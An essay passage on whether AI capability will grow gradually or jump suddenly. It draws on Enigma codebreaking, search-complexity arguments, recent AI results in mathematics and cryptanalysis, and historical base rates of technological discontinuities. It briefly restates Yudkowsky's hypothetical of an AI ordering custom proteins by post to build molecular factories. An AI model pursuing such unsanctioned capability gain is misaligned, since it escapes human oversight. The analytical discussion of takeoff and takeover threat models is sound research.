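Ultra was the cover name for intelligence from the decoded messages. Writers disagree about how much it shortened the war. Miller quotes the historian David Kahn's conclusion that it saved two years of war and millions of lives. Carter says the Enigma successes shortened the war significantly. Laird calls Bletchley Park's contribution vital but not decisive, because industrial production, the fighting and alliance politics also mattered.

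Ultra's effect on the length of the war can't be tested. Without it, the Allies might have built more escort ships or delayed the invasion of France. Any estimate that Ultra shortened the war by two years also has to allow for the atomic bomb, which the United States had ready three months after Germany surrendered.

Oehlen asks a narrower question about Atlantic shipping. He collected 43,272 decoded U-boat messages from December 1942 to the end of the war and matched them with the daily records of 676 U-boats. When a message revealed where a U-boat was, he compared its results over the next few days with those of other U-boats on patrol that hadn't recently revealed their positions. The two groups had performed about equally well beforehand.

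On an average day, a U-boat on patrol sank about 0.0089 merchant ships, or roughly one every 112 days. After the Allies decoded its position, the figure fell by 0.0072, a drop of about 80 percent. The likely reason is that the Allies steered ships away from it. Oehlen counts 7,443 revealed positions and six days of reduced sinkings for each:

7,443 × 6 × 0.0072 ≈ 322 ships saved

He then simulates how many more U-boats would have been at sea if the Allies had never used decoded positions to sink any, and estimates that these would have sunk another 99 ships. This brings the estimated number of ships saved to 421. Since 601 ships were actually lost in the period, losses without the decoded messages would have been about 1,022, so the messages reduced losses by roughly 40 percent.

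The 80 percent drop is the stronger result, because it comes from comparing U-boats at the same time. The total depends on more assumptions, including that the Allies would have done nothing else to make up for the missing intelligence. As a check, Oehlen also compares German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones before and after December 1942, which suggests a reduction of about 32 percent. He doesn't estimate the effect on the length of the war.

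The Allies sank only about one extra U-boat for every 90 positions they decoded. Oehlen thinks they were partly holding back to protect the secret, as they did in the Mediterranean, where they attacked enemy shipping only if a second source, such as a reconnaissance flight, could explain how they had found it. The effect on U-boats was larger in 1944 and 1945, when the secret had less time left to be useful, though better radar and more aircraft could also explain some of the increase.

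German officers became suspicious several times, but each investigation concluded that Enigma was safe. This part of the analogy therefore holds up well, although keeping the secret meant losing more ships. Oehlen estimates that about 80 more ships would have survived if the Allies had attacked U-boats as effectively throughout the war as they did in its last two years. Even this large, undetected advantage was not a decisive strategic advantage, since the Allies still had to fight Germany for years.

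### Sudden results from gradual work

The clearest threshold in the Enigma story was between having almost the right settings for a day and having exactly the right ones. Once the codebreakers had a network's correct settings, they could read everything sent on it that day, but a message decrypted with one rotor a step out of place came out as gibberish.

Decoding speed created a second threshold, because a U-boat's position was of little use to a convoy that had already met it. On the morning of 12 October 1941, Bletchley Park began decoding messages that showed four U-boats threatening convoy SC48. By 1.15 that afternoon the convoy had orders to change course. Three days later the convoy ran into another U-boat and lost three ships. Bletchley Park decoded the relevant German orders 26 hours too late. A gradual improvement in decoding speed could therefore determine whether an individual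 convoy avoided attack.

Over many convoys, the effect was more gradual. U-boat operators changed some of their settings only every second day, so the codebreakers had less to find on even dates. In 1944 and 1945, when solving a day's settings took about 30 hours on average, they solved those for even dates about eight hours faster. Oehlen finds that U-boats hit 23 percent fewer merchant ships on even dates. Slightly faster decoding therefore saved some additional ships, and there was no single speed at which the benefit suddenly appeared.

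The ability to break Enigma mostly built up over more than a decade, as the Poles and the British added methods, machines and trained people, and lost some of their methods along the way. Reading the messages didn't always bring immediate results either. When the British first read U-boat messages quickly, in the spring of 1941, shipping losses hardly changed, and Oehlen suggests that the Allies were still learning how to use the information. After December 1942, monthly losses fell from almost 100 ships to fewer than 20. Some of that fall had other causes, but by then the Allies had an organisation that could use a decoded message to reroute a convoy within hours.

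## Whether intelligence is a search like codebreaking

Enigma is a good model for AI only if building a capable mind is like finding a key. In both cases, people search an enormous number of candidates (the search space) for one that works. The two searches differ mainly in how much people learn from a wrong guess.

### What a near miss is worth

A combination lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations. If the lock gives no feedback until every dial is right, a thief has to try about five billion on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a hundred tries are enough. The search space is the same in both cases, but the clicks give partial credit by showing that one wrong guess is better than another.

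Cipher designers try to remove any sign that a guess is partly right. With a good modern cipher, a 128-bit key with one wrong bit produces gibberish as complete as a random key does. Enigma's makers overlooked one such sign. Codebreakers could test the rotor settings without knowing the plugboard, so they could tell when that part of the key was right.

A language model gets partial credit throughout its training. Suppose it gives the correct next word a probability of 1 percent, and a tiny change to one parameter raises that to 1.1 percent. The loss (here the negative natural logarithm of the probability) falls from 4.61 to 4.51. The model is still nearly always wrong, but the lower loss shows which way to adjust that parameter. Gradient descent works out the direction for billions of parameters at once. It fails against a good cipher, because no small change to a wrong key brings the output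 closer to the message.

| | Breaking a cipher | Building a generally capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | One key | Many possible systems, some better than others |
| How people check | Readable text appears at once | Many separate tests, none of them complete |
| Value of a near miss | Almost none | Often nearly as much as full success |
| Who opposes the search | A designer who wants it to fail | Nobody |

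The lack of a single test also makes progress smoother. Suppose general competence consists of a thousand skills, and AI acquires each one overnight, at a random time within a ten-year period. It would gain about a hundred skills each year, give or take ten, so its overall ability would rise in nearly a straight line. A jump would occur only if a common cause led AI to acquire hundreds of skills together.

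Human evolution suggests that intelligence isn't much like a cipher. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that natural selection went through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before it produced humans. If partly correct guesses gave no advantage, 10^40 blind guesses would be about enough to find one particular string of 133 bits, or 17 bytes. Even if most of our 750 megabytes of DNA is junk and many other genomes would also have worked, small improvements must have helped at nearly every stage.

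### Problems that are locks

Even if AI improves gradually, some of the problems it works on are all-or-nothing. A proof with a gap in it doesn't prove the theorem, and a password with one wrong letter doesn't work.

Suppose a problem has a trillion candidate solutions and a computer can test a million a day. The search would take about 1,400 years on average. Now suppose better methods cut the number of candidates tenfold every year. After three years the search would still take more than a year, but after four years it would take 50 days, and after five years, five days. Outsiders would see no result for years and then a sudden solution, although the method had improved at a steady rate.

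Solving a single problem, like breaking a code, would change the world suddenly only if it made something very large possible. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by post and uses them to build molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020. It gave biologists an extremely useful tool, but no molecular factories followed. Designing new proteins that do a particular job and making them work together are further problems.

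### Exponential effort for linear gains

Huge search spaces are also the basis of an argument that self-improving AI will stall. Yudkowsky, who rejects the argument, calls this outcome the "intelligence fizzle". In most interesting problems, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so each equal step in performance takes more work than the last. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w). If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

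*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar case from experience. Its author added half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga computer and, years later, 2,048 megabytes to a Dell. The two upgrades felt about equally useful, because each doubled the machine's memory.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out how long each generation takes to design. antigonus made this point more precise in a comment on lukeprog's *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011). A smarter designer can build a machine of any given level more easily, but the process speeds up only if the designer builds something smarter than itself in less time than its own makers took to build it.

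### Chess again

Chess is the standard example of hard search. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine by about 35. Ignoring lines that can't affect the choice of move reduces that factor to about six at best. Looking ten moves further ahead then takes about 60 million times as much work.

Playing strength in chess rises roughly in line with search depth. A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy pointed out that the best programs' Elo ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like this, intelligence grows at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, so it grows barely faster than a straight line. The post leaves open whether machine design is like chess,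 but argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion have to show that it isn't.

But the straight line depends on the scale. Elo ratings are themselves logarithmic, because every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, a hundredfold increase adds about 400, which gives the new version ten-to-one odds against the old one. The returns diminish sharply when measured in rating points, but the odds grow with the square root of computing power, which is a much better return. Neither scale measures how good a machine is at designing AI. Direct estimates of the returns to AI research, as we saw, fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

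The rule about search depth also holds only while the program stays the same. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations a second, while Rybka reached about 3,200 on 2.8 billion, about a quarter as many. At 60 points per doubling, gaining those 500 points from hardware alone would have taken about 320 times Deep Blue's computing power.

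This comparison is rougher than it looks, because Deep Blue did most of its searching on special chess chips, which a count of ordinary operations leaves out, and because the two ratings come from different sets of opponents. Still, better software clearly produced large gains that would have come very slowly from hardware alone. Those gains took many programmers 11 years, so they were fast progress rather than a sudden discovery.

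Yudkowsky also argues that extra thinking did not bring sharply diminishing returns as brains evolved. Human brains use about 20 percent of the body's energy, so if returns had diminished sharply, any mutation that made the brain more efficient should have led to a smaller brain doing the same work. Instead, brains grew about fourfold. Extra thinking must therefore have been worth the energy it used for most of that time, though the growth doesn't show how large the returns were or whether they continue above the human level.

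### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorem seems to put a more basic limit on intelligence. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance when its results are averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does well on some problems must do badly on others.

To see why, imagine a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then a thousand heads followed by tails is just as likely as a thousand and one heads. No forecaster can beat 50 percent, however clever. But nobody would bet on tails. A simple rule from the 18th century, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of another head at:

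(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2) = 1,001 ÷ 1,002

The rule beats chance wherever coins have a lasting bias. It misses alternating heads and tails, which a person spots at once, so a person is the more general forecaster. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) uses this example to show that some methods can be much more general than others in a world with patterns, even though all methods perform equally well on average across every imaginable world.

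*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems are highly structured and that neural networks are well suited to that structure. The paper measures structure by the length of the shortest program that can output the data. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, but ordinary text and photographs can be shortened a lot. The no free lunch theorem gives each patternless string the same weight as a string that encodes ordinary text.

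The theorem therefore has very little bearing on AI in general. It does describe ciphers fairly well, because their designers try to ensure that a codebreaker can learn nothing from past guesses.

### Good enough answers

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen contends that every step of the argument from hard search is doubtful or false. The argument is that most tasks that matter belong to classes of problem that become intractable as they grow, so even the best AI will solve only slightly larger problems than people can, earn only slightly greater rewards and change the world only slightly.

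One reply is that the proofs of difficulty usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, which hardly anyone needs. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The number of routes grows very quickly as cities are added, and no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. But by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible, which is close enough for a delivery company. People can also change a problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow white lines painted on the floor.

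Another reply is that complexity theory ignores constant factors. It describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, but not how long a given machine takes. One solver can be a thousand times faster than another even if the work grows just as steeply for both, and an AI can also get more hardware.

This matters for a model by the writer Ramez Naam, which Branwen criticizes. Suppose an AI of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2, and difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence wanted. Doubling the designer's intelligence then multiplies the intelligence it can build by only about 1.41. On the simplest reading, successive generations reach 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and never get past 4. But this assumes each generation makes one attempt with a fixed amount of computing and then stops. If the AI keeps working and its results add up, the same square rule gives steady growth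 with no ceiling, though still not an explosion.

Branwen's last main reply is that small advantages compound. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at about 2,882, and the program Komodo was rated about 3,358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game against Carlsen. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Similarly, a shipping company that saved another one or two percent through better planning could have a major advantage, because its profit margin may be only a few percent.

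These replies address the claim that AI must stay weak. They don't make a sudden jump more likely, and the point about good enough answers makes one less likely. If a route that is nearly the shortest is worth nearly as much as the shortest, then each small improvement in a solver adds a little value. Compounding can produce a threshold effect, but mainly in contests where a small lead decides who gets the whole prize.

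### Chollet's case

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a broader argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence suited to particular problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialized for living as a human, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.

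Chollet also argued that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago had no books or mathematics, and people with exceptionally high IQs today don't have proportionally more power. On this view, most of human intelligence is in tools, books and institutions. That larger system has long been improving itself, and Chollet thought its progress was roughly linear.

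Replying for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that most of these arguments would also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees depend on their environment too. Humans can work on the Moon and octopuses can't, because human learning carries over to places where humans didn't evolve. He also doubts that differences between people set a limit for machines, since the cleverest person who ever lived had a brain of ordinary size running at ordinary speed.

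Part of Chollet's case is out of date. He described the AI of 2017 as extremely specialised, which was fair for programs that played Go or sorted pictures, but a single language model in 2026 can write software, translate and do research mathematics.

Yudkowsky disputes that groups are always stronger than individuals. In 1999, Kasparov won a four-month chess game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from young masters. In a later note, Yudkowsky admits that Kasparov could read the team's discussions while they couldn't read his thoughts, which weakens the example a good deal. But an AI could avoid some of the team's difficulties by copying what one program knows directly into another.

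Chollet's best point, made in the podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He accepted that any kind of problem solving can speed up. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for experiments.

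Even a factor of 50 requires thinking to be nearly all of the work. If a share s of research time can't be sped up at all and the rest becomes a thousand times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ 1,000)

A fiftyfold speed-up requires s to be about 2 percent. If s is 10 percent, progress is about ten times faster. These aren't firm limits, because researchers could reorganise their work to wait less, but they show how much even a small bottleneck can limit the speed-up. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would be a very large change.

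Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree less than it seems about how science has progressed. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear, but blames bureaucracy and the difficulty of coordinating people, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone isn't enough, but thinks science has been accelerating because each generation builds better tools for the next. There is no agreed unit of scientific progress, so whether it looks linear depends heavily on what people count.

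### A counterexample in three dimensions

In July 2026, AI solved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem that has most of the features of a lock. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant, then the map can be reversed, so no two points can land in the same place.

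Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. His very casual post on X supplied the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The mathematician Terence Tao explains the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

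(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Anyone can check the counterexample with a page of algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

Finding the map was much harder. It consists of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, so its determinant could have contained 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which had to vanish. The map has only 360 coefficients, 120 for each polynomial. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try. Tao thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

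Tao splits the problem into three properties and builds towards each separately. The construction starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same product, which is how the map sends three points to the same place. The remaining work is to cut the construction down to three dimensions without losing this property. This explanation shows that the problem had enough structure for a clever search to avoid nearly all of the search space, much as Turing's method avoided trying every plugboard setting. Mathematicians worked it out after the discovery, however, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map.

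The result counts against the idea that exponentially large search spaces will keep AI close to human performance. It is weaker evidence for a sudden jump in AI itself. A conjecture is either open or settled, so even steady improvement in the models would produce results that seem sudden. The two-dimensional case was still open when Tao wrote.

### HAWK and AES

Later that month, Anthropic published two attacks by its model Claude Mythos on encryption methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on the blog Cryptography Engineering that he thought only one was really significant.

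That one was an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist future quantum computers. The attack roughly halves the number of bits of security, so a scheme meant to withstand 2^128 steps of work could be broken in 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Breaking the full scheme would still take exponential time, and doubling the key size would restore its strength. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and larger keys remove most of the reason for using it. Green thinks it is now very unlikely to become a standard. The model used no new mathematics in the attack, but applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before.

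The second result concerns AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, and Mythos attacked a weakened version with seven. Others had already broken seven rounds, and the new attack is a modest improvement on one from 2013. It needs 2^89 operations and 2^105 messages that the attacker must get the key's owner to encrypt. Collecting that many messages at a billion billion a second would take about 1.3 million years, so nobody can run the attack in practice.

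Green's explanation for the difference fits the idea of partial credit. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy, and he doubts that many more hours of machine intelligence will untangle them without an entirely new technique. Signature schemes need a neat mathematical structure that lets the owner of a key do something nobody else can, which attackers can try to exploit. He adds that few people have studied these structures closely, so AI has plenty of room to make progress.

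Better algorithms have broken codes that once seemed out of reach. In 1977, mathematicians set a challenge called RSA-129, which was to find the two prime factors of a 129-digit number. A commenter on the LessWrong essay about doublings recalls an estimate that this would take 10^15 years, even at a billion of the necessary arithmetic steps a second. Researchers factored the number in 1994, mainly because of better methods. But they had been factoring longer and longer numbers until then, so people who followed the field could see it coming. Codebreakers also test their methods on deliberately weakened ciphers, with fewer rounds or shorter keys, which gives them a record of gradual progress while the full cipher is still unbroken.

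### Beyond problems with an answer key

All these successes are on problems where somebody can check the answer. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck. Models produce real results, but they are even better at producing false results that look real. The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because anyone could run the code against a weakened version and see whether it recovered the key. For the AES result, experts have to go through the argument. Even when a computer has checked a proof, an expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

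Suppose that one in 20 of a model's results is correct. If a computer can test them, rejecting the other 19 takes almost no effort. If an expert needs a day to check each one, finding a correct result takes 20 days on average. When half of the model's results are correct, it takes two days. So the same model can seem superhuman in a field where computers can test its results and barely useful in one where experts must check them. In the latter field, its value rises gradually as it becomes more reliable.

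There is reason to expect some of the skill to carry over, because mathematics requires planning, noticing mistakes and giving up on bad ideas, which are useful almost everywhere. Green also reports that models made real progress within five months on some of the research questions he puts to them. But he compares working with them to wading in a pond where the bottom suddenly drops away, because a model goes from helpful to useless at a fairly definite line. That line is slowly moving outwards.

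AI research falls somewhere between codebreaking and open-ended work. A researcher can find out within hours whether a change lowers the loss of a small model. Learning whether the change also helps the largest models can take months, and no single test shows whether the result has better judgement. OpenAI's agents fit this pattern, since they did well at checking training runs while researchers still complained about their judgement. Self-improvement could go fastest in the parts with quick tests. Those parts also have the most partial credit, so even very fast progress there would probably come as a long series of small gains.

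## How often technologies have jumped in the past

Arguments about the nature of intelligence haven't settled whether AI will jump, so some researchers have turned to history. They can use how often past technologies have jumped as a base rate, then adjust it for whatever is special about AI.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) is the most detailed search for sudden jumps in technological progress. It collected inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, chose measures for each and looked for historical data. The result was 21 case studies and 38 trends, on subjects ranging from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. These included 88 discontinuities each equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, 39 of which were equal to more than a hundred years.

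Many of the 88 aren't very convincing. For example, the data on book production are noisy and come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a point a century ahead of the best-guess curve isn't surprising. The group therefore also judged whether each jump clearly departed from its past trend. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and clear. Grace (2020) goes through them in *Discontinuous progress in history* and suggests causes, some of which are guesses.

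| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | A burst of pyramid building |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | An ambitious iron design with little commercial sense |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of short messages | 2,085 | Electric signals replaced ships |
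| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of short messages | 1,335 | A much faster cable |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 | A goal few had pursued |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | About 350 | Aeroplanes reached the necessary range |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a single span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | A new source of energy and huge spending |
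| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of weapons crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A new class of materials |

Several famous inventions did not clearly cause jumps. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in syphilis deaths or cases, which were already falling fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin probably put output per worker 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, but the data from before the gin are too poor to be sure.

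### The *Great Eastern*

The passenger steamship *Great Eastern*, which entered the water in 1858, had about six times the volume of its largest rival. No long record of the world's largest ships exists, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, which were nearly as large as the largest civilian ship of 1855. If warships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight. A sixfold increase over 416 years implies that the trend was rising by only about 0.4 percent a year.

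But warships had been growing faster and faster, and a different curve also fits them well:

capacity = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constant c is negative, so the denominator falls to zero in about 1869, when the predicted ship size becomes infinite. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early on this curve, because ships of every size were due by 1869. An intelligence explosion could follow a similar curve. Ships soon stopped growing, though, and nobody built one longer than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

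Better engineering explains part of the leap, since iron hulls could be much longer than wooden ones. Poor business judgment may explain the rest. The owners never filled the ship's cargo holds, and its first American venture took in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 they had expected. A company can produce a jump simply by building something far bigger than customers want.

### The transatlantic telegraph

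Until 1858, a message between New York and London went by ship and took over a week. The first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts chose for its comparison, would have taken about four hours, but one longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month. The next working one took another eight years, mostly because its promoter, Cyrus Field, had trouble raising money after the failure. The new cable was so much faster that the first cable's jump is barely visible on a graph that includes both.

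The telegraph was a huge advance in the speed of short messages, but not on every measure of communication. AI Impacts also measured the amount of information that telecommunications equipment could carry, multiplied by the distance, from 1840 to 2015, and found no discontinuity as large as ten years of progress at the previous rate.

### Nuclear weapons

The biggest jump among the ten is in the power of explosives, measured by how many kilograms of TNT match one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, this ratio rose from around 0.5 to 2, which is two doublings. The Nagasaki bomb raised it to about 4,500, or another 11 doublings. At the earlier rate, those 11 doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using its full set of data, estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress.

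Early nuclear bombs, however, were not significantly cheaper than TNT or ammonium nitrate for the same explosive power, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2025). Explosive power per dollar may therefore not have jumped in 1945. The jump in power per kilogram still mattered a great deal, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

Besides the new source of energy, Grace lists several features that could explain why this jump was so large. The Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists understood that such a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale, so small nuclear weapons never went through a long period of gradual improvement. A nuclear bomb also doesn't work at all without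 a critical mass of material.

### Jumps that people could have predicted

Two of the ten events happened because a technology had to reach a certain range before its performance counted. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at up to about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and crossing the ocean required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time an aeroplane managed this in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic therefore jumped, even though aeroplanes had improved fairly gradually over those sixteen years.

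Ballistic missiles are an even clearer case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its initial speed, and crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft on AI Impacts' list of earlier crossings flew at 288 knots, so the first missile able to cross the ocean had to break the record for crossing speed by a huge margin. Anyone who had followed the speeds of both rockets and aircraft could have predicted this.

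The jump in range made by the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from about 75 miles away in the First World War, had a different cause. Armies could perhaps have built such a gun earlier but had no good reason to. The Paris Gun's shells climbed about 42 kilometres, but they were small, and the gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Its main purpose was to frighten Parisians.

A jump can also be the start of a faster trend. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before new ceramic materials in the late 1980s raised the rate to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace says this quick count needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason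 to expect more fast progress afterwards.

### How the count depends on the method

AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps, so its figures overstate how common jumps are, and the group calls the figures a loose upper bound. Its ten events also overlap, since four come from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

Other choices lower the count. The researchers studied some trends for only short periods and could have missed jumps at other times. They also didn't count a jump as a clear case when the earlier data were poor, which rules out most candidates from before 1800. The printing press is not on the list, although book production doubled about every 43 years after its invention, compared with every 104 years before.

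The frequency of discontinuities also varied greatly with the kind of measure. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Another six tracked how well a product did its main job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and had only two, neither of them large. People put most of their effort into a product's main job, which may be why performance at that job improves more smoothly. If so, AI's overall usefulness should be less prone to jumps than any one of its skills.

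The same data can yield several base rates. The figures below are Grace's, for jumps that were both large and clear.

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one such jump | 32% |
| Chance of such a jump in a given trend in a given year | 0.1% |
| New data points that were such jumps | 1.4% |
| Total progress that came from such jumps | 14% |

The 32 percent figure covers whatever stretch of each trend's history AI Impacts studied, from a few years to thousands. The 14 percent figure is probably the most useful for AI. If a measure of AI ability is going to rise from well below the best human researchers to well above them, this is roughly the chance that a jump carries it past their level. Even 14 percent is probably too high because of how AI Impacts chose its trends.

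### Sempere's fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology to avoid choosing cases that looked like jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere judges that 19 of them had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the discontinuities were big, which gives a base rate of 24 percent across the 50 technologies, much higher than the 5 percent that some people in the 2021 debate on AI progress used as a starting point.

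Sempere judged 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent, to be plausibly big cases. This is lower than AI Impacts' 32 percent, but AI Impacts measured how many promising candidates held up, while Sempere measured how many items on a fairly ordinary list looked promising. He assumes that a third of his 12 cases would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or 8 percent. As a small check on this assumption, an AI Impacts researcher pointed out that the group had already studied seven of the cases Sempere considered plausibly big and had confirmed three of them.

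Sempere's method has weaknesses. He relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own judgement, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. He also counts condoms as one technology and all of robotics as another. A broad field is more likely to contain a jump somewhere, though many such jumps would matter little to the field as a whole.

For AI, Sempere raises his estimate to about 30 percent for a large, clear jump at some point, at a rate of perhaps 2 percent a year if AI is the kind of technology that has one. He says he didn't reach these numbers in a principled way. They imply this chance of a jump within a particular ten-year period:

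0.3 × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 0.055

Even if AI is fairly likely to jump at some point, the chance that it does so in the decade when it reaches human level is only about 5 percent, unless there is some reason for a jump to happen then.

Even a sudden rise in spending like the Manhattan Project's would put AI only a few years ahead of its trend, because the computing power used for AI was already growing so fast. A reader of Sempere's essay estimated that a secret AI project of that kind would cost about a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. At the rate computing power was growing, a ten-thousandfold increase amounted to slightly under four years of progress.

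### Christiano and Yudkowsky on precursors

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues for gradual progress and tries to explain why jumps are rare. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. It also argues that AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent system would already transform the world.

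He added in 2021 that competition removes easy large gains, because if a small change could make a valuable product ten times better, one of the many people working on it would probably have found it. He accepts that AlphaGo beat the trend for Go programs, but thinks the jump equalled only a few years of progress and happened because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected companies to spend so heavily on AI that nobody could repeat this, and spending has since risen enormously.

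Yudkowsky replied that people can always find precursors after the event, but a precursor with most of the technology may have less than a tenth of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago became critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these weren't aeroplanes "that flew but 80% slower". No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of its ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions.

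Yudkowsky also doubts that competition leads people to fund every approach. In a discussion with Christiano, he compared the cost of the Wrights' aeroplane with everything people were spending on ways to travel. The total was large, but hardly any of it went into the approach that worked. Investors could likewise spend a trillion dollars on AI research without funding a strange prototype that somebody is building outside the mainstream.

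The Wright brothers are a weaker example of a sudden jump than they seem. There was a sharp line between machines that could fly under their own power and machines that couldn't, but the 1903 aeroplane was a slightly worse version of a useful one. It could barely leave the ground, and it took another 16 years before an aeroplane beat ships across the Atlantic. Christiano thinks new technologies usually start out worse than what they replace, and that in important fields people notice them and invest before they catch up.

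Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's view much better, because nobody used a nuclear bomb a tenth as powerful a few years earlier. A slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, but the exceptions can be extremely important.

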